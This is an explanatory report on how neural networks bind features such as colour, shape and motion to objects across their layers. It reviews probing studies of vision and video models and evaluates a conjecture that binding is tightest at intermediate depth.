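# Feature binding across the layers of neural networks

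## What binding is, and how a network's layers are examined

Feature binding is the representation of which features belong to the same object, not just which features are present. A feature is any property that something in the input can have, such as being red, being square or moving left. The binding problem comes from neuroscience, where researchers ask how the brain joins a colour and a shape that separate groups of neurons register. It also arises in artificial neural networks, because they too spread the description of a scene over many units.

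A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same four features (red, blue, square and circle) as a scene with a red circle and a blue square. A network with one unit for each feature would switch on the same four units for both scenes, so no later stage of processing could work out from those units which scene had produced them. The ambiguity grows if a scene can contain any combination of the four possible objects (red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle), because seven of those combinations contain all four features.

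*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gave the standard statement of this problem for artificial networks. In its example, a red apple and a green pear produce the same list of features as a green apple and a red pear. The paper divides the problem into segregation (carving the raw input into entities), representation (keeping the information about each entity separate) and composition (using the entities to predict and reason). The coloured shapes are a problem of representation. Greff and colleagues regard binding as a limitation of the networks themselves, and not just of our understanding of them, because the architecture and weights largely determine how information flows and are fixed after training. That judgement predates all the vision models described below, and whether it holds for them is an empirical question.

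One solution is to give each combination its own unit, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. This works for two colours and two shapes, but ten colours, ten shapes and ten directions of motion would take 1,000 units, compared with 30 to represent each feature separately. Greff and colleagues also object that features specific to each object share no common format, so the network cannot easily compare a red square with a blue one.

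Many networks appear to represent a feature as a direction in the space of their activations, and a scene as a weighted sum of such "feature vectors". The problem survives the change. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum has no structure, so that a duck perched on a capybara gets the same vector as a capybara perched on a duck. For the coloured shapes:

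v(red) + v(square) + v(blue) + v(circle) = v(red) + v(circle) + v(blue) + v(square)

One remedy they survey is to multiply each object's features by a different matrix before adding. With matrices A and B, the scene with the red square becomes A[v(red) + v(square)] + B[v(blue) + v(circle)]. The scene with the red circle becomes A[v(red) + v(circle)] + B[v(blue) + v(square)], which is a different vector. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices (roughly, random rotations), A v(red) and B v(red) point in nearly unrelated directions, so a later layer can check separately whether the object encoded with A is red and whether the object encoded with B is. The drawback is that the same space must hold twice as many vectors, which makes reading any one of them back noisier. A single vector can therefore carry binding, but only examining trained networks can show whether they do anything similar.

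### Layers, patches and attention

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations, which are numbers, and produces new ones. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, which split the input into pieces called tokens and keep one vector of activations per token. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one. In a vision transformer, it is a patch, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and in a video model it is usually a block of that width and height spanning two frames. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) ran one such video model on 16-frame clips, each of which became 14 by 14 patches at 8 time steps, or 1,568 tokens. The claim examined here originates in that paper's conjecture about velocity.

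Each layer adds its output to the token's vector and passes the sum on. This running sum is called the residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas cite the proposal that it works as a communication channel, where one layer adds data that later layers can use.

Within a layer, one component processes each token separately, and another, attention, moves information between tokens. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from each token. The match between one token's query and another's key sets a weight, and the first token receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that information moves between patches in a vision transformer only through attention. If the model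 joins features from different patches, it must therefore use relations between tokens.

Binding usually has to combine features from different patches of an image. A patch in the middle of a large red square contains red but no edges or corners, so the information that the object is square has to come from patches further out. Position helps, since the tokens carry information about their location and two features at the same place probably belong to one object. Greff and colleagues use the term spatial slots for an arrangement with one compartment per location. They note that a moving object may change slots, which makes it harder to maintain the object's identity over time.

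Networks differ in their number of layers, so it is convenient to give a layer's position as its relative depth, a fraction from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The large version of V-JEPA 2, one of the video models that Joseph and colleagues studied, has layers numbered 0 to 23, so layer 8 has a relative depth of 8/23, or about 0.35. "Intermediate depth" means away from both ends, but the term has no agreed limits. Results at 0.35 and 0.78 can both be called "the middle", so descriptions of intermediate depth should include the fraction.

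### Probes and interventions

To find out what a layer holds, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the activations of a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. Joseph and colleagues mostly use linear probes, which compute Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations and W and b are learned in training. They train a probe at every layer to predict, for example, the direction in which a ball rolls, test it on videos it wasn't trained on, and plot the score against depth. For direction, the score is R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

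A curve that rises with depth should be read as a gain in accessible information, meaning the information about the input that a decoder of stated, limited power can extract. The total information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its activations only from the previous layer's activations.

The result also depends heavily on what the probe receives. Joseph and colleagues mostly average the activations over all tokens before passing them to the probe. An average is a kind of sum, so it raises the same problem as the duck and the capybara. Given the average for a clip with two balls, a probe might recover both colours and both directions but not which colour goes with which direction, unless the network has already marked the pairing in a way that survives averaging. For reasons like this, they also train probes that keep the patches separate.

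A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers intervene by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect. An ablation is an intervention that removes or blocks a component. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between tokens close together in space and time, in layers about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2. The R² for motion direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying still images, fell only from 33.7 to 33.1 per cent, so the damage was fairly specific to motion.

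### What the vision models learn to predict

A network's training objective is the error that training reduces. Five models or families of models recur in the evidence from vision.

- DINOv2 learns from images without captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, train a student network to match the output of a teacher (a running average of earlier versions of the student) on different crops of the same image, and on patches that only the teacher receives.
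- CLIP learns from captioned images. Its task, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) set out in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, is to predict which caption in a batch goes with which image.
- A masked autoencoder, or MAE, reconstructs missing pixels. In the version that He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, the missing part is typically 75 per cent of the patches.
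- VideoMAE does the same for video with 90 to 95 per cent of the blocks missing. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, hide the same places in every frame, so that the model cannot simply copy a still region from the next frame.
- V-JEPA 2 also fills gaps in video, but it predicts a learned representation of the hidden blocks where VideoMAE predicts their pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, argue that this lets the model leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact place of every blade of grass.

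The training objective probably affects the layers nearest the output most. During training, an MAE's main network, the encoder, passes its output to a smaller decoder, which produces the pixels and is discarded afterwards. He and colleagues found that a linear probe on the encoder's output classified 65.5 per cent of ImageNet images correctly when the decoder had one block, and 73.5 per cent when it had eight. They argue that an autoencoder's last layers specialise in reconstruction, and that a deeper decoder takes over this work, leaving the encoder's output more abstract. This is some reason to look for a good description of objects before the end of a network, although He and colleagues measured classification rather than binding.

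### Features, patches and entities

Researchers use the word binding for several tasks, and a network could succeed at one and fail at another.

The scenes with the square and the circle require assigning features to an object. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat an object as a set of features and measure the information a representation contains about which objects are present, beyond what the list of features provides. In one of their examples, a scene contains a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Blue and square are both present, so only binding information can rule out a blue square. People also sometimes fail at this, and in Balint's syndrome, a clinical condition that Li and colleagues mention, perception of the features stays intact but binding is impaired.

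Li and colleagues study object grouping, or whether two patches belong to the same object. They train probes on pairs of patches, and their illustrations include overlapping deer, where the probe has to tell one deer from another. Grouping is narrower than assigning features to objects. A representation might mark all the patches of a square as belonging together and still make it hard to recover from them that the square is red. According to Huang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Li's, evidence that vision transformers represent which patches belong together had left open whether they also represent which features belong together.

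In language models, binding usually means linking an entity in a text to its attribute. If a text says that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris, the model has to link each person to the right city. Li and colleagues summarise work by Feng and Steinhardt, among others, on how language models do this. The activations contain a component, the binding ID, that marks a person and a city as belonging together, whatever their names. Researchers can edit this component to swap which city the model links to each person. Part of the task is easier with text than with pictures, because names and cities are separate words and the model does not first have to work out where one object ends and the next begins. Applying a result about binding IDs to moving balls therefore requires further argument.

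### The claim and why it matters

This report examines the claim that neural networks bind features to their objects most tightly in their middle layers and more loosely near the input and output. Joseph and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis about velocity in video models, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

Binding matters to interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. Suppose a clip shows a red ball and a blue ball, both moving left, and a researcher wants to change the model's representation of the red ball's motion without changing the blue ball's. Joseph and colleagues made a related edit. By adjusting dozens of directions in activation space together, about a third of the way through the network, they brought the decoded direction of motion to within half a degree of a chosen angle. But each of their synthetic videos contained only one ball, so the edit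 could not affect the wrong one. With two balls, it could change the represented motion of the wrong ball or of both.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe how subtracting a vector found by a probe might fail to remove a feature, even when the probe works well. In their hypothetical case, a layer of a language model multiplies some information about the previous word by a matrix A and adds the result to each word's vector. A word's vector may then contain v(toxic), which concerns the word itself, or A v(toxic), which concerns the previous word. A probe for toxicity might find only A v(toxic), and a researcher who subtracted that vector would leave v(toxic) in place. They call this analysis speculative, and it is about words, but attention moves information between the patches of two balls in the same way. "Moving left" could have one vector for the ball a patch shows and another for the ball next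 to it.

The choice of layer matters for the same reason. At a layer where direction is easy to decode but only weakly bound to a particular ball, a researcher can tell that something in the clip is moving left without knowing which ball it is.

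## What it means for features to be tightly bound

Calling features tightly or loosely bound treats binding as a matter of degree, which Huang and colleagues measure in bits. They describe a scene with two lists. The feature code, F, has an entry for every possible feature, which is 1 if anything in the scene has that feature and 0 otherwise. The object code, O, has a similar entry for every possible object, meaning every combination of features. If the scene contains a red square and a blue circle, F has a 1 for each of red, blue, square and circle. O has a 1 for the red square and the blue circle, and a 0 for the red circle and the blue square.

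Let Z be a representation of the scene, such as one layer's activations. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code before anyone looks at Z. Two equally likely possibilities make 1 bit, four make 2 bits, and N make log₂ N. H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has seen Z. Binding information is the difference:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Some of this is only information about features, because anyone who learns that there is a red square also learns that there is something red. To remove that part, Huang and colleagues suppose that the observer already knows F, and ask what Z adds. The result is the conditional binding information:

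I(O;Z|F) = H(O|F) − H(O|Z,F)

It also equals I(O;Z) − I(F;Z), because O determines F: a complete list of the objects is enough to work out which features are present. The uncertainty about O therefore splits into two parts, H(O) = H(F) + H(O|F). It splits in the same way for an observer who has seen Z, so that H(O|Z) = H(F|Z) + H(O|Z,F). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

I(O;Z) = I(F;Z) + I(O;Z|F)

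A reasonable exact definition of "tightness" is the conditional binding information divided by H(O|F), its largest possible value. This ratio ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the representation holds no information about the objects except which features are present.

Suppose only two scenes occur, each half the time: a red square with a blue circle, and a red circle with a blue square. Both scenes contain the same four features, so H(F) is 0, while H(O) and H(O|F) are both 1 bit. A representation scores 1 bit if it differs between the scenes and 0 if it is the same for both.

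A test of binding needs at least two objects that could exchange features. If a clip contains one ball, and the feature code includes red and moving left, then the ball must be red and moving left, so H(O|F) is 0 however accurately a probe decodes the direction. Joseph and colleagues decoded direction from clips of one ball, so they measured feature information, I(F;Z), rather than binding.

A code can also score highly on this measure by counting features without pairing them. If the seven combinations of the four coloured shapes that contain all four features are equally likely, H(O|F) is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A plain sum of feature vectors recovers about 2.5 of those bits, or 90 per cent, without any pairing. It distinguishes the scenes with three or four objects by how many red things or squares they contain, and confuses only the two scenes with two objects. Comparing scenes that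 also match in their feature counts avoids this problem. *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper by Huang, Li and colleagues, presents a dataset of this kind, with pairs of images that have identical bags of features but different objects.

### Sums and products

Adding feature vectors gives the two scenes the same total, so the sum carries 0 bits of information about which scene is present, and no probe can use it to tell them apart.

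A network can bind features by multiplying their vectors before adding. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed joining two vectors by their tensor product, written ⊗, which is the list of all products of an element of one with an element of the other. The network then represents a whole structure by adding the tensor products for its parts. Smolensky wanted to bind variables to values, such as a position in a string to the letter that occupies it, but the same method can bind a colour to a shape.

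Let v(red) and v(square) both be (1, 0), and let v(blue) and v(circle) both be (0, 1). Each tensor product has four elements, in the order red-square, red-circle, blue-square, blue-circle:

v(red) ⊗ v(square) + v(blue) ⊗ v(circle) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

v(red) ⊗ v(circle) + v(blue) ⊗ v(square) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The scenes now have different vectors, so the code yields the full 1 bit. For any choice of vectors, the difference between the two totals is [v(red) − v(blue)] ⊗ [v(square) − v(circle)], which is zero only if the two colours share a vector or the two shapes do.

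With these vectors, the tensor product is the same as having one unit for each combination. If the vectors instead spread each feature over many units, each combination gets a pattern of activity rather than its own unit. Smolensky shows that the parts can still be recovered exactly as long as the structure stays within the network's capacity, and that accuracy declines gradually beyond it. But the tensor product grows as it does with separate units, so three features with 100 numbers each need a million products.

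A network could also leave the multiplication to whatever reads the representation. Take the matrix code that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, where one object's features pass through a matrix A and the other's through a matrix B. Suppose the network sometimes uses A for the red object and sometimes B, equally often. There are then four possible vectors, two for the scene with the red square (P₁ and P₂) and two for the scene with the red circle (Q₁ and Q₂):

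P₁ = A[v(red) + v(square)] + B[v(blue) + v(circle)]

P₂ = A[v(blue) + v(circle)] + B[v(red) + v(square)]

Q₁ = A[v(red) + v(circle)] + B[v(blue) + v(square)]

Q₂ = A[v(blue) + v(square)] + B[v(red) + v(circle)]

Both pairs have the same total: P₁ + P₂ = Q₁ + Q₂. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so its scores for the two P vectors must add up to the same number as its scores for the two Q vectors. It cannot score both Ps above both Qs, and the best it can do is 0 bits. A probe that can multiply has no such trouble. It checks whether the A object is both red and square, or the B object is:

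[Z·Av(red)] × [Z·Av(square)] + [Z·Bv(red)] × [Z·Bv(square)]

If the feature vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular after the matrices have acted on them, this is 1 for both Ps and 0 for both Qs. The representation already contained the bit, but extracting it requires multiplication. With the tensor product code, a linear probe is enough because the network has already done the multiplication.

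Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that small trained networks can do something like this. They trained pairs of transformers on synthetic scenes of up to two objects, with one transformer encoding the scene and the other encoding a query about a feature or an object. They kept some combinations of features out of training and tested on scenes made entirely of those combinations. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to train on about half before they could reliably recognise the rest; with 2,500 or more, about 30 per cent was usually enough. They then tried to predict the models' scene vectors from a formula. A formula that only added feature vectors got the features right but the objects wrong, and adding product terms recovered the objects. Across about 500 models, a product formula was a better fit for those that generalised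 better.

The same formula predicted features well in CLIP and DINOv2, but its accuracy on objects was close to zero. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP has in effect memorised a vector for each combination of features, whereas their own models learned a rule for making one. So transformers can learn a solution based on products, but at least two widely used vision models seem not to have learned it in that simple form.

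### How much binding a vision model contains

Nobody can compute H(O|Z) directly for real activations, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with a probe. They train the probe to assign a probability to each possible answer, then calculate its loss as the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the right answer. On average over the scenes, this loss can never be lower than H(O|Z), so a better probe brings the estimate down closer to the true value.

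In the two-scene example, a calibrated probe that is right 90 per cent of the time assigns 90 per cent probability to each of its answers. Its loss is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.47 bits, so it recovers 0.53 of the 1 bit. A probe with the same accuracy that assigned 99 per cent probability to each answer would recover only 0.32 bits.

The main experiment used DINOv2-Large and images of coloured shapes, with 8 colours and 8 shapes giving 64 possible objects. Each image used 6 of the colours and 6 of the shapes, and contained 18 of their 36 possible combinations, placed at random without overlap. Given the colours and shapes, there are about 8 billion ways to choose the 18 objects, so H(O|F) is 32.9 bits. The test images used sets of colours and shapes that never occurred together in training.

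The probes read either the image's spatial tokens, one per patch, or its summary token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image.

| Probe | What it reads | Conditional binding information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary token | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
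| Attention | All spatial tokens | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The quadratic probe can multiply pairs of activations, and this accounts for nearly all the improvement. The deep probe, with about 3 million parameters, does only slightly better. Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted quadratic probe, which multiplies a reading of the object's colour by a reading of its shape, and uses the same colour reading for red squares and red circles. It had a sixth of the parameters and lost only 2.4 bits. Much of the binding that a probe can find in the summary token therefore seems to be a colour multiplied by a shape.

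The linear probe's figure of 0.8 per cent is less reliable than it looks, because such a small share can depend heavily on how much feature information is subtracted. For every probe on the summary token, Huang and colleagues subtracted the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe could recover. A linear probe recovered only 2.6 bits about the features. Subtracting 2.6 bits instead would leave the linear probe with 3.1 bits, or about 9 per cent, which is still far below the other probes.

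Some of the 42.4 per cent could also come from counting, since the number of red objects or squares varies from image to image, and I(O;Z|F) alone can't rule this out. By a rough calculation, knowing the exact count of every colour and every shape would provide more than half of the 32.9 bits. The linear probe's poor result is some evidence against this explanation, because a linear probe could easily have read the counts from a code that simply added feature vectors.

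Uselis and colleagues got a very different result with linear probes, which recovered the objects from CLIP's image vectors with 96 per cent accuracy. The most likely reason is that their scenes had two objects rather than 18. When they subtracted the part of each vector that the separate features could explain, accuracy on features fell from 94 to 5 per cent, but accuracy on objects fell only to 85 per cent, so the vectors had a component specific to the objects. However, probes on an untrained network already recovered the objects with 71 per cent accuracy, so a fair amount of binding information reaches the output unless the network destroys it.

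That also affects how to interpret the 94.1 per cent for the spatial tokens. The attention probe learns which tokens to look at for each object, takes a weighted average of them and applies a quadratic probe to the average. When the object was present, the probe almost always gave its highest weight to a patch that showed it. Since the objects never overlapped, finding the right patch is most of what pairing requires. The pixels also contain all of the pairing information, and the result shows that DINOv2-Large has preserved nearly all of it in a form that a fairly simple probe can use.

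The share also depends on the scenes. Huang and colleagues ran another experiment on three-dimensional objects that partly hid one another, combining the summary token with an average of the spatial tokens. DINOv2-Large's share was 45.0 per cent when the camera was near the ground and 58.7 per cent when it was raised and the objects hid less of each other. A comparison between layers would have to use the same scenes for each layer.

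All of these representations come from the final layer, at a relative depth of 1. The study does not compare layers, so it contributes only its measure to the question of depth.

### Scores based on geometry

Measuring binding from the arrangement of a model's vectors, with probes only as a check, would be convenient. The 2025 workshop paper by Huang and colleagues proposes a binding score that uses the principal angles between concept subspaces. A concept subspace is the set of directions that a model uses to represent a concept such as colour. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to planes and larger spaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other, and the next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen. Two adjacent walls of a room have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees,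 because they share a vertical edge and are otherwise perpendicular.

The paper validates the score with linear or non-linear probes, and some check of this kind is essential. In a code that simply adds feature vectors, the colour directions might be perpendicular to the shape directions or only 30 degrees from them, and the two-scene example yields 0 bits in either case. The angles between features can affect how easily a probe separates colour from shape without giving any information about which colour goes with which shape.

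Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, give an empirical reason for the same caution. They tested 26 vision models on matching a picture to another with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. Three measures of how evenly each model's vectors spread over the available dimensions had correlations of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.02 with accuracy. A measure of how many independent ways the output responds to small changes in the input had a correlation of 0.69. Principal angles between concepts are more specific than the overall spread of the vectors, so this doesn't refute the proposed score, but it shows that a plausible geometric measure can be almost uncorrelated with accuracy.

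### Why total binding information cannot peak in the middle

If "most tightly bound at intermediate depth" means that the middle layers hold the most binding information, the claim is false for any ordinary network. Later layers can lose the information that distinguishes the two scenes, but they can't restore it, because each layer's only input is the previous layer's output. If the scenes produced identical activations at layer 5, they would also produce identical activations at every later layer.

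This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Huang and colleagues prove the version for binding. For an input X and layers Z₁ to Zₙ,

I(O;X|F) ≥ I(O;Z₁|F) ≥ … ≥ I(O;Zₙ|F)

The pixels have at least as much binding information as any layer, and the first layer has at least as much as the tenth. In practice, the amount may be almost the same at every layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that a transformation preserves all the information about its input if it never gives two different inputs the same output. They imagine a code that assigns a different whole number to every sentence. The code contains as much information about a sentence's grammar as a language model's activations do, but it is useless for almost any purpose.

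So a peak in the middle layers must reflect something else. It could be how easily a probe can extract the information, which activations contain it, or whether the network uses it.

### Accessible information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In principle, the encrypted text contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text, since someone with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. But a normal reader can use only the decrypted text.

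Their definition limits the observer to a stated family of probes, V, such as all linear probes. H_V(O|Z) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can achieve when it receives Z, and H_V(O) is the lowest it can achieve without Z. The usable information, or accessible information, is the difference:

I_V(Z → O) = H_V(O) − H_V(O|Z)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller family, computation such as decryption can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the computation makes existing information easier to use without creating any more.

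The definition also covers the R² scores in the video experiments. Xu and colleagues show that when a linear probe's errors follow a standard bell curve, the usable information is R² multiplied by the total variance of the quantity being predicted. So when Joseph and colleagues plotted R² for direction against depth, they were plotting accessible information about direction.

Accessible binding information can peak in the middle of a network. For example, the first layer of a three-layer network could use the matrix code, with A and B assigned to the two objects at random. The second layer could add the tensor products while preserving a record of which object had which matrix, and the third could return to the matrix code. The total binding information would be 1 bit throughout, and a quadratic probe would recover all of it at every layer. A linear probe would recover 0 bits at the first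 layer, 1 at the second and 0 at the third, so whether this network binds most tightly in the middle depends on the probe. The example is artificial, but the training objective's influence on the last layers could produce something like the third step in real networks.

Which of two large models binds features better can depend on how binding is measured. On images with 7 colours and 7 shapes, Huang and colleagues' probes recovered 47.7 per cent of the conditional binding information from a large CLIP model and 41.8 per cent from DINOv2-Large. Chung and Kim instead compared images directly by the similarity of their vectors, without training a probe to find the objects, and DINOv2-Large scored 23.8 per cent to the large CLIP model's 13.0 per cent. Part of the reversal may be due to the features, since Chung and Kim tested shapes and positions rather than shapes and colours. Still, a claim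 that one model or layer binds better than another is incomplete unless it specifies the method of measurement.

The identity I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z), which subtracts feature information, is exact for total information but can fail for accessible information, where probes are limited to a particular family. A linear probe might be bad at identifying which features are present but good at pairing them once given the list. Hewitt and colleagues offer a direct method, which for binding would train one probe on F alone and another on F and Z together. The difference between their losses would measure only what the representation adds to the list of features.

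This can change the shape of a curve over depth. Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in two language models, treating the input layer as already known. In ELMo, which has two layers above its input layer, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits of information in the first (relative depth 0.5) and 0.16 bits in the second (relative depth 1). Their method gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, half the decline. In RoBERTa, which has twelve such layers, the apparent fading of part-of-speech information in the later layers came only from the part already available at the input. A curve for binding could be misleading in the same way. If later layers made colour and direction harder to read separately, a probe for "red ball moving left" would get worse even if the pairing was as accessible as before.

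### Location and use

The data-processing inequality applies to a whole layer but not to a single token, because attention can bring in information from other tokens. When the token for the middle of a red square picks up the square's shape as well as its colour, the token's binding information rises, while the layer's total stays the same or falls. If later layers move that information elsewhere, a probe on the square's own patches would show a peak at intermediate depth.

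At the final layer of DINOv2-Large, the best probe on the summary token recovered 42.4 per cent of the conditional binding information, compared with 94.1 per cent from the spatial tokens. A curve across layers based only on the summary token, or on an average over patches, might rise because the network was copying the pairing there, even if the pairing was easy to find in the individual patches much earlier.

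Information about which features belong together can be accessible in a model's representation even when the model doesn't use it effectively. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP a search task in which the target shares its colour with some of the surrounding objects and its shape with others, so only the combination distinguishes it. A classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors could detect the target, but CLIP's own method, which compares the image vector with a caption's vector, did no better than chance.

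Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own probes. Testing whether a network uses the pairing requires an intervention that changes the pairing but leaves the features alone. If a clip shows a red ball moving left and a blue ball moving right, researchers could edit the activations to represent the red ball moving right and the blue ball moving left, then check whether the model's predictions change to match. Research on binding IDs in language models has used edits of this kind. The edit should have the most effect at layers where the rest of the network still depends on the pairing, which may be earlier or later than the layer where a probe reads it best.

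## The claim that an object's motion is bound to it at intermediate depth

Joseph and colleagues propose the claim in an appendix, as a possible explanation for one follow-up experiment. Most of their paper is about the depth at which physical information becomes readable in a video model, and the claim relies on those results.

### The jump at a third of the way through

The researchers studied several sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, a later version of VideoMAE. Their main test used IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos in which objects either obey physics or break it. In an impossible video, an object might vanish behind a screen, change shape while hidden, or reappear somewhere its motion could not have taken it. At every layer, they trained a probe to separate possible videos from impossible ones.

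In the early layers, the probes scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. At a relative depth of about 0.33, accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent. It peaked in the middle third of the network and then fell towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the region of the jump the Physics Emergence Zone. The jump came at the same depth for all three kinds of violation.

Probes for counting objects, classifying still images and recognising actions in ordinary video showed no such jump, but probes for detecting whether a video's frames were out of order showed a similar one. Joseph's team conclude that the zone has to do with coherence across space and time. The counting result is slight evidence against the idea that the network first assembles its objects at this depth, since that might be expected to improve counting. But a single frame is often enough for a count, so I would not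 put much weight on the result either way.

The other main experiment used 392 synthetic videos of one ball rolling across a flat floor, seen from above, with 8 directions, 7 speeds and 7 starting positions. In another 280 videos, the ball accelerated from rest. Probes could read speed and acceleration from the early layers onwards, but direction only from the zone. Velocity combines speed and direction, so a claim about velocity at intermediate depth is mostly about direction.

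Blocking attention to both nearby positions and nearby time steps caused the drop in R² for direction described earlier, from 0.97 to 0.14. Blocking only positions up to 3 patches away left R² at 0.95, and blocking only adjacent time steps left it at 0.94. The combined block also reduced accuracy on IntPhys from 78.3 to 61.7 per cent. The network therefore seems to compute direction from local comparisons, and its readable information about plausibility seems to depend on some of the same computations.

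Direction and plausibility are nonetheless stored separately. Joseph and colleagues compared the subspaces of activation space that carry each of them in V-JEPA 2 Large. From the zone to shortly before the output, the direction subspace captured 7 to 13 per cent of the plausibility subspace, about as much as a random subspace of the same size would. A curve showing where plausibility is readable therefore does not necessarily show where velocity is readable.

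### The predictor experiment and the conjecture

V-JEPA 2's encoder is trained with a predictor, a second network that uses the encoder's output to predict the representation of the hidden blocks. To test whether a predictor works better with the encoder's middle layers than with its last ones, Joseph and colleagues trained a predictor from scratch on each layer of V-JEPA 2 Large. They tested each predictor with a method that Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had adapted from cognitive science in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The method uses prediction error as a measure of surprise. Given a pair of videos, one possible and one impossible, a model is correct if its error is larger on the impossible one.

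Predictors trained on the middle third of the encoder did best. Predictors trained on layer 0 also did well, even though an ordinary probe on that layer does badly. Joseph's team says this is probably because the predictor does some of the learning itself.

They leave the explanation to future work but hypothesize that the result may have to do with binding, and with where a velocity is most "bound" to its object. They add that by the last layers, the representation suits the training objective and does not necessarily preserve anything at the level of objects.

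The two-sentence conjecture doesn't specify the depth at which binding is tightest, but its contrast with the end of the network makes little sense unless that depth is in the middle third. It also doesn't define "bound" in measurable terms.

The preprint came out in February 2026, and Meta's page for the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is dated July. Joseph and colleagues rewrote the abstract for that version, keeping the sharp transition but dropping a sentence about physical representations peaking after it and degrading towards the output. Neither abstract mentions binding, so the change does not indicate whether the conjecture is still in the published appendix.

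### The argument step by step

Joseph and colleagues don't set out a formal argument, but their reasoning seems to be this:

1. Physical information is most readable in the middle of the network.
2. A predictor works best when it starts from the middle layers.
3. The last layers serve the training objective, at some cost to information about individual objects.
4. Therefore, velocity is most tightly bound to its object in the middle.

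The claim is inferred from the reported finding that predictions from the middle layers are better than those from the last layers. The difference could be explained if the middle layers kept each velocity with its object and the last layers didn't. The strength of this inference depends on whether the observations hold up and whether something simpler would explain them equally well.

### Where physical information peaks

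Several groups have studied the depth at which physical information appears in other models and on other videos. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues trained probes at four relative depths (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) in five video encoders and one video generator, using two newer benchmarks. IntPhys2 has possible and impossible videos like IntPhys, but in more complex scenes. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) has pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, and a probe gets credit only if it is right about both. In *What, Where, and How* (2026), Musa, Forghani and colleagues also used IntPhys2, and separately tested whether probes could read camera motion. Their team included Joseph and one other researcher from the original study.

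In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate a video by removing noise in small steps. To find out how such a model represents a real video, they ran the process backwards, from the video towards noise, and probed the activations along the way. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) studied a small 12-layer VideoMAE using the original IntPhys. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports how early a probe can read the direction of motion itself.

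| Study | Model | What the probe reads | Relative depth of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | Plausibility (IntPhys) | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Punzo and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Plausibility (IntPhys2, MVP) | 1 in five of six comparisons |
| Punzo and colleagues | VideoMAE-v2 | Plausibility (IntPhys2, MVP) | 0.5 in four of six comparisons |
| Esmati and colleagues | Three diffusion models | Plausibility (IntPhys, InfLevel) | 0.63, 0.72 and 0.76 |
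| Alam | VideoMAE, 12 layers | Plausibility (IntPhys) | 0.45, almost level with 0 |
| Musa and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | Plausibility (IntPhys2) | None: near chance throughout |
| Musa and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | Camera motion | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* | V-JEPA 2 Large | Direction of motion | 100% accuracy by 0.30 |

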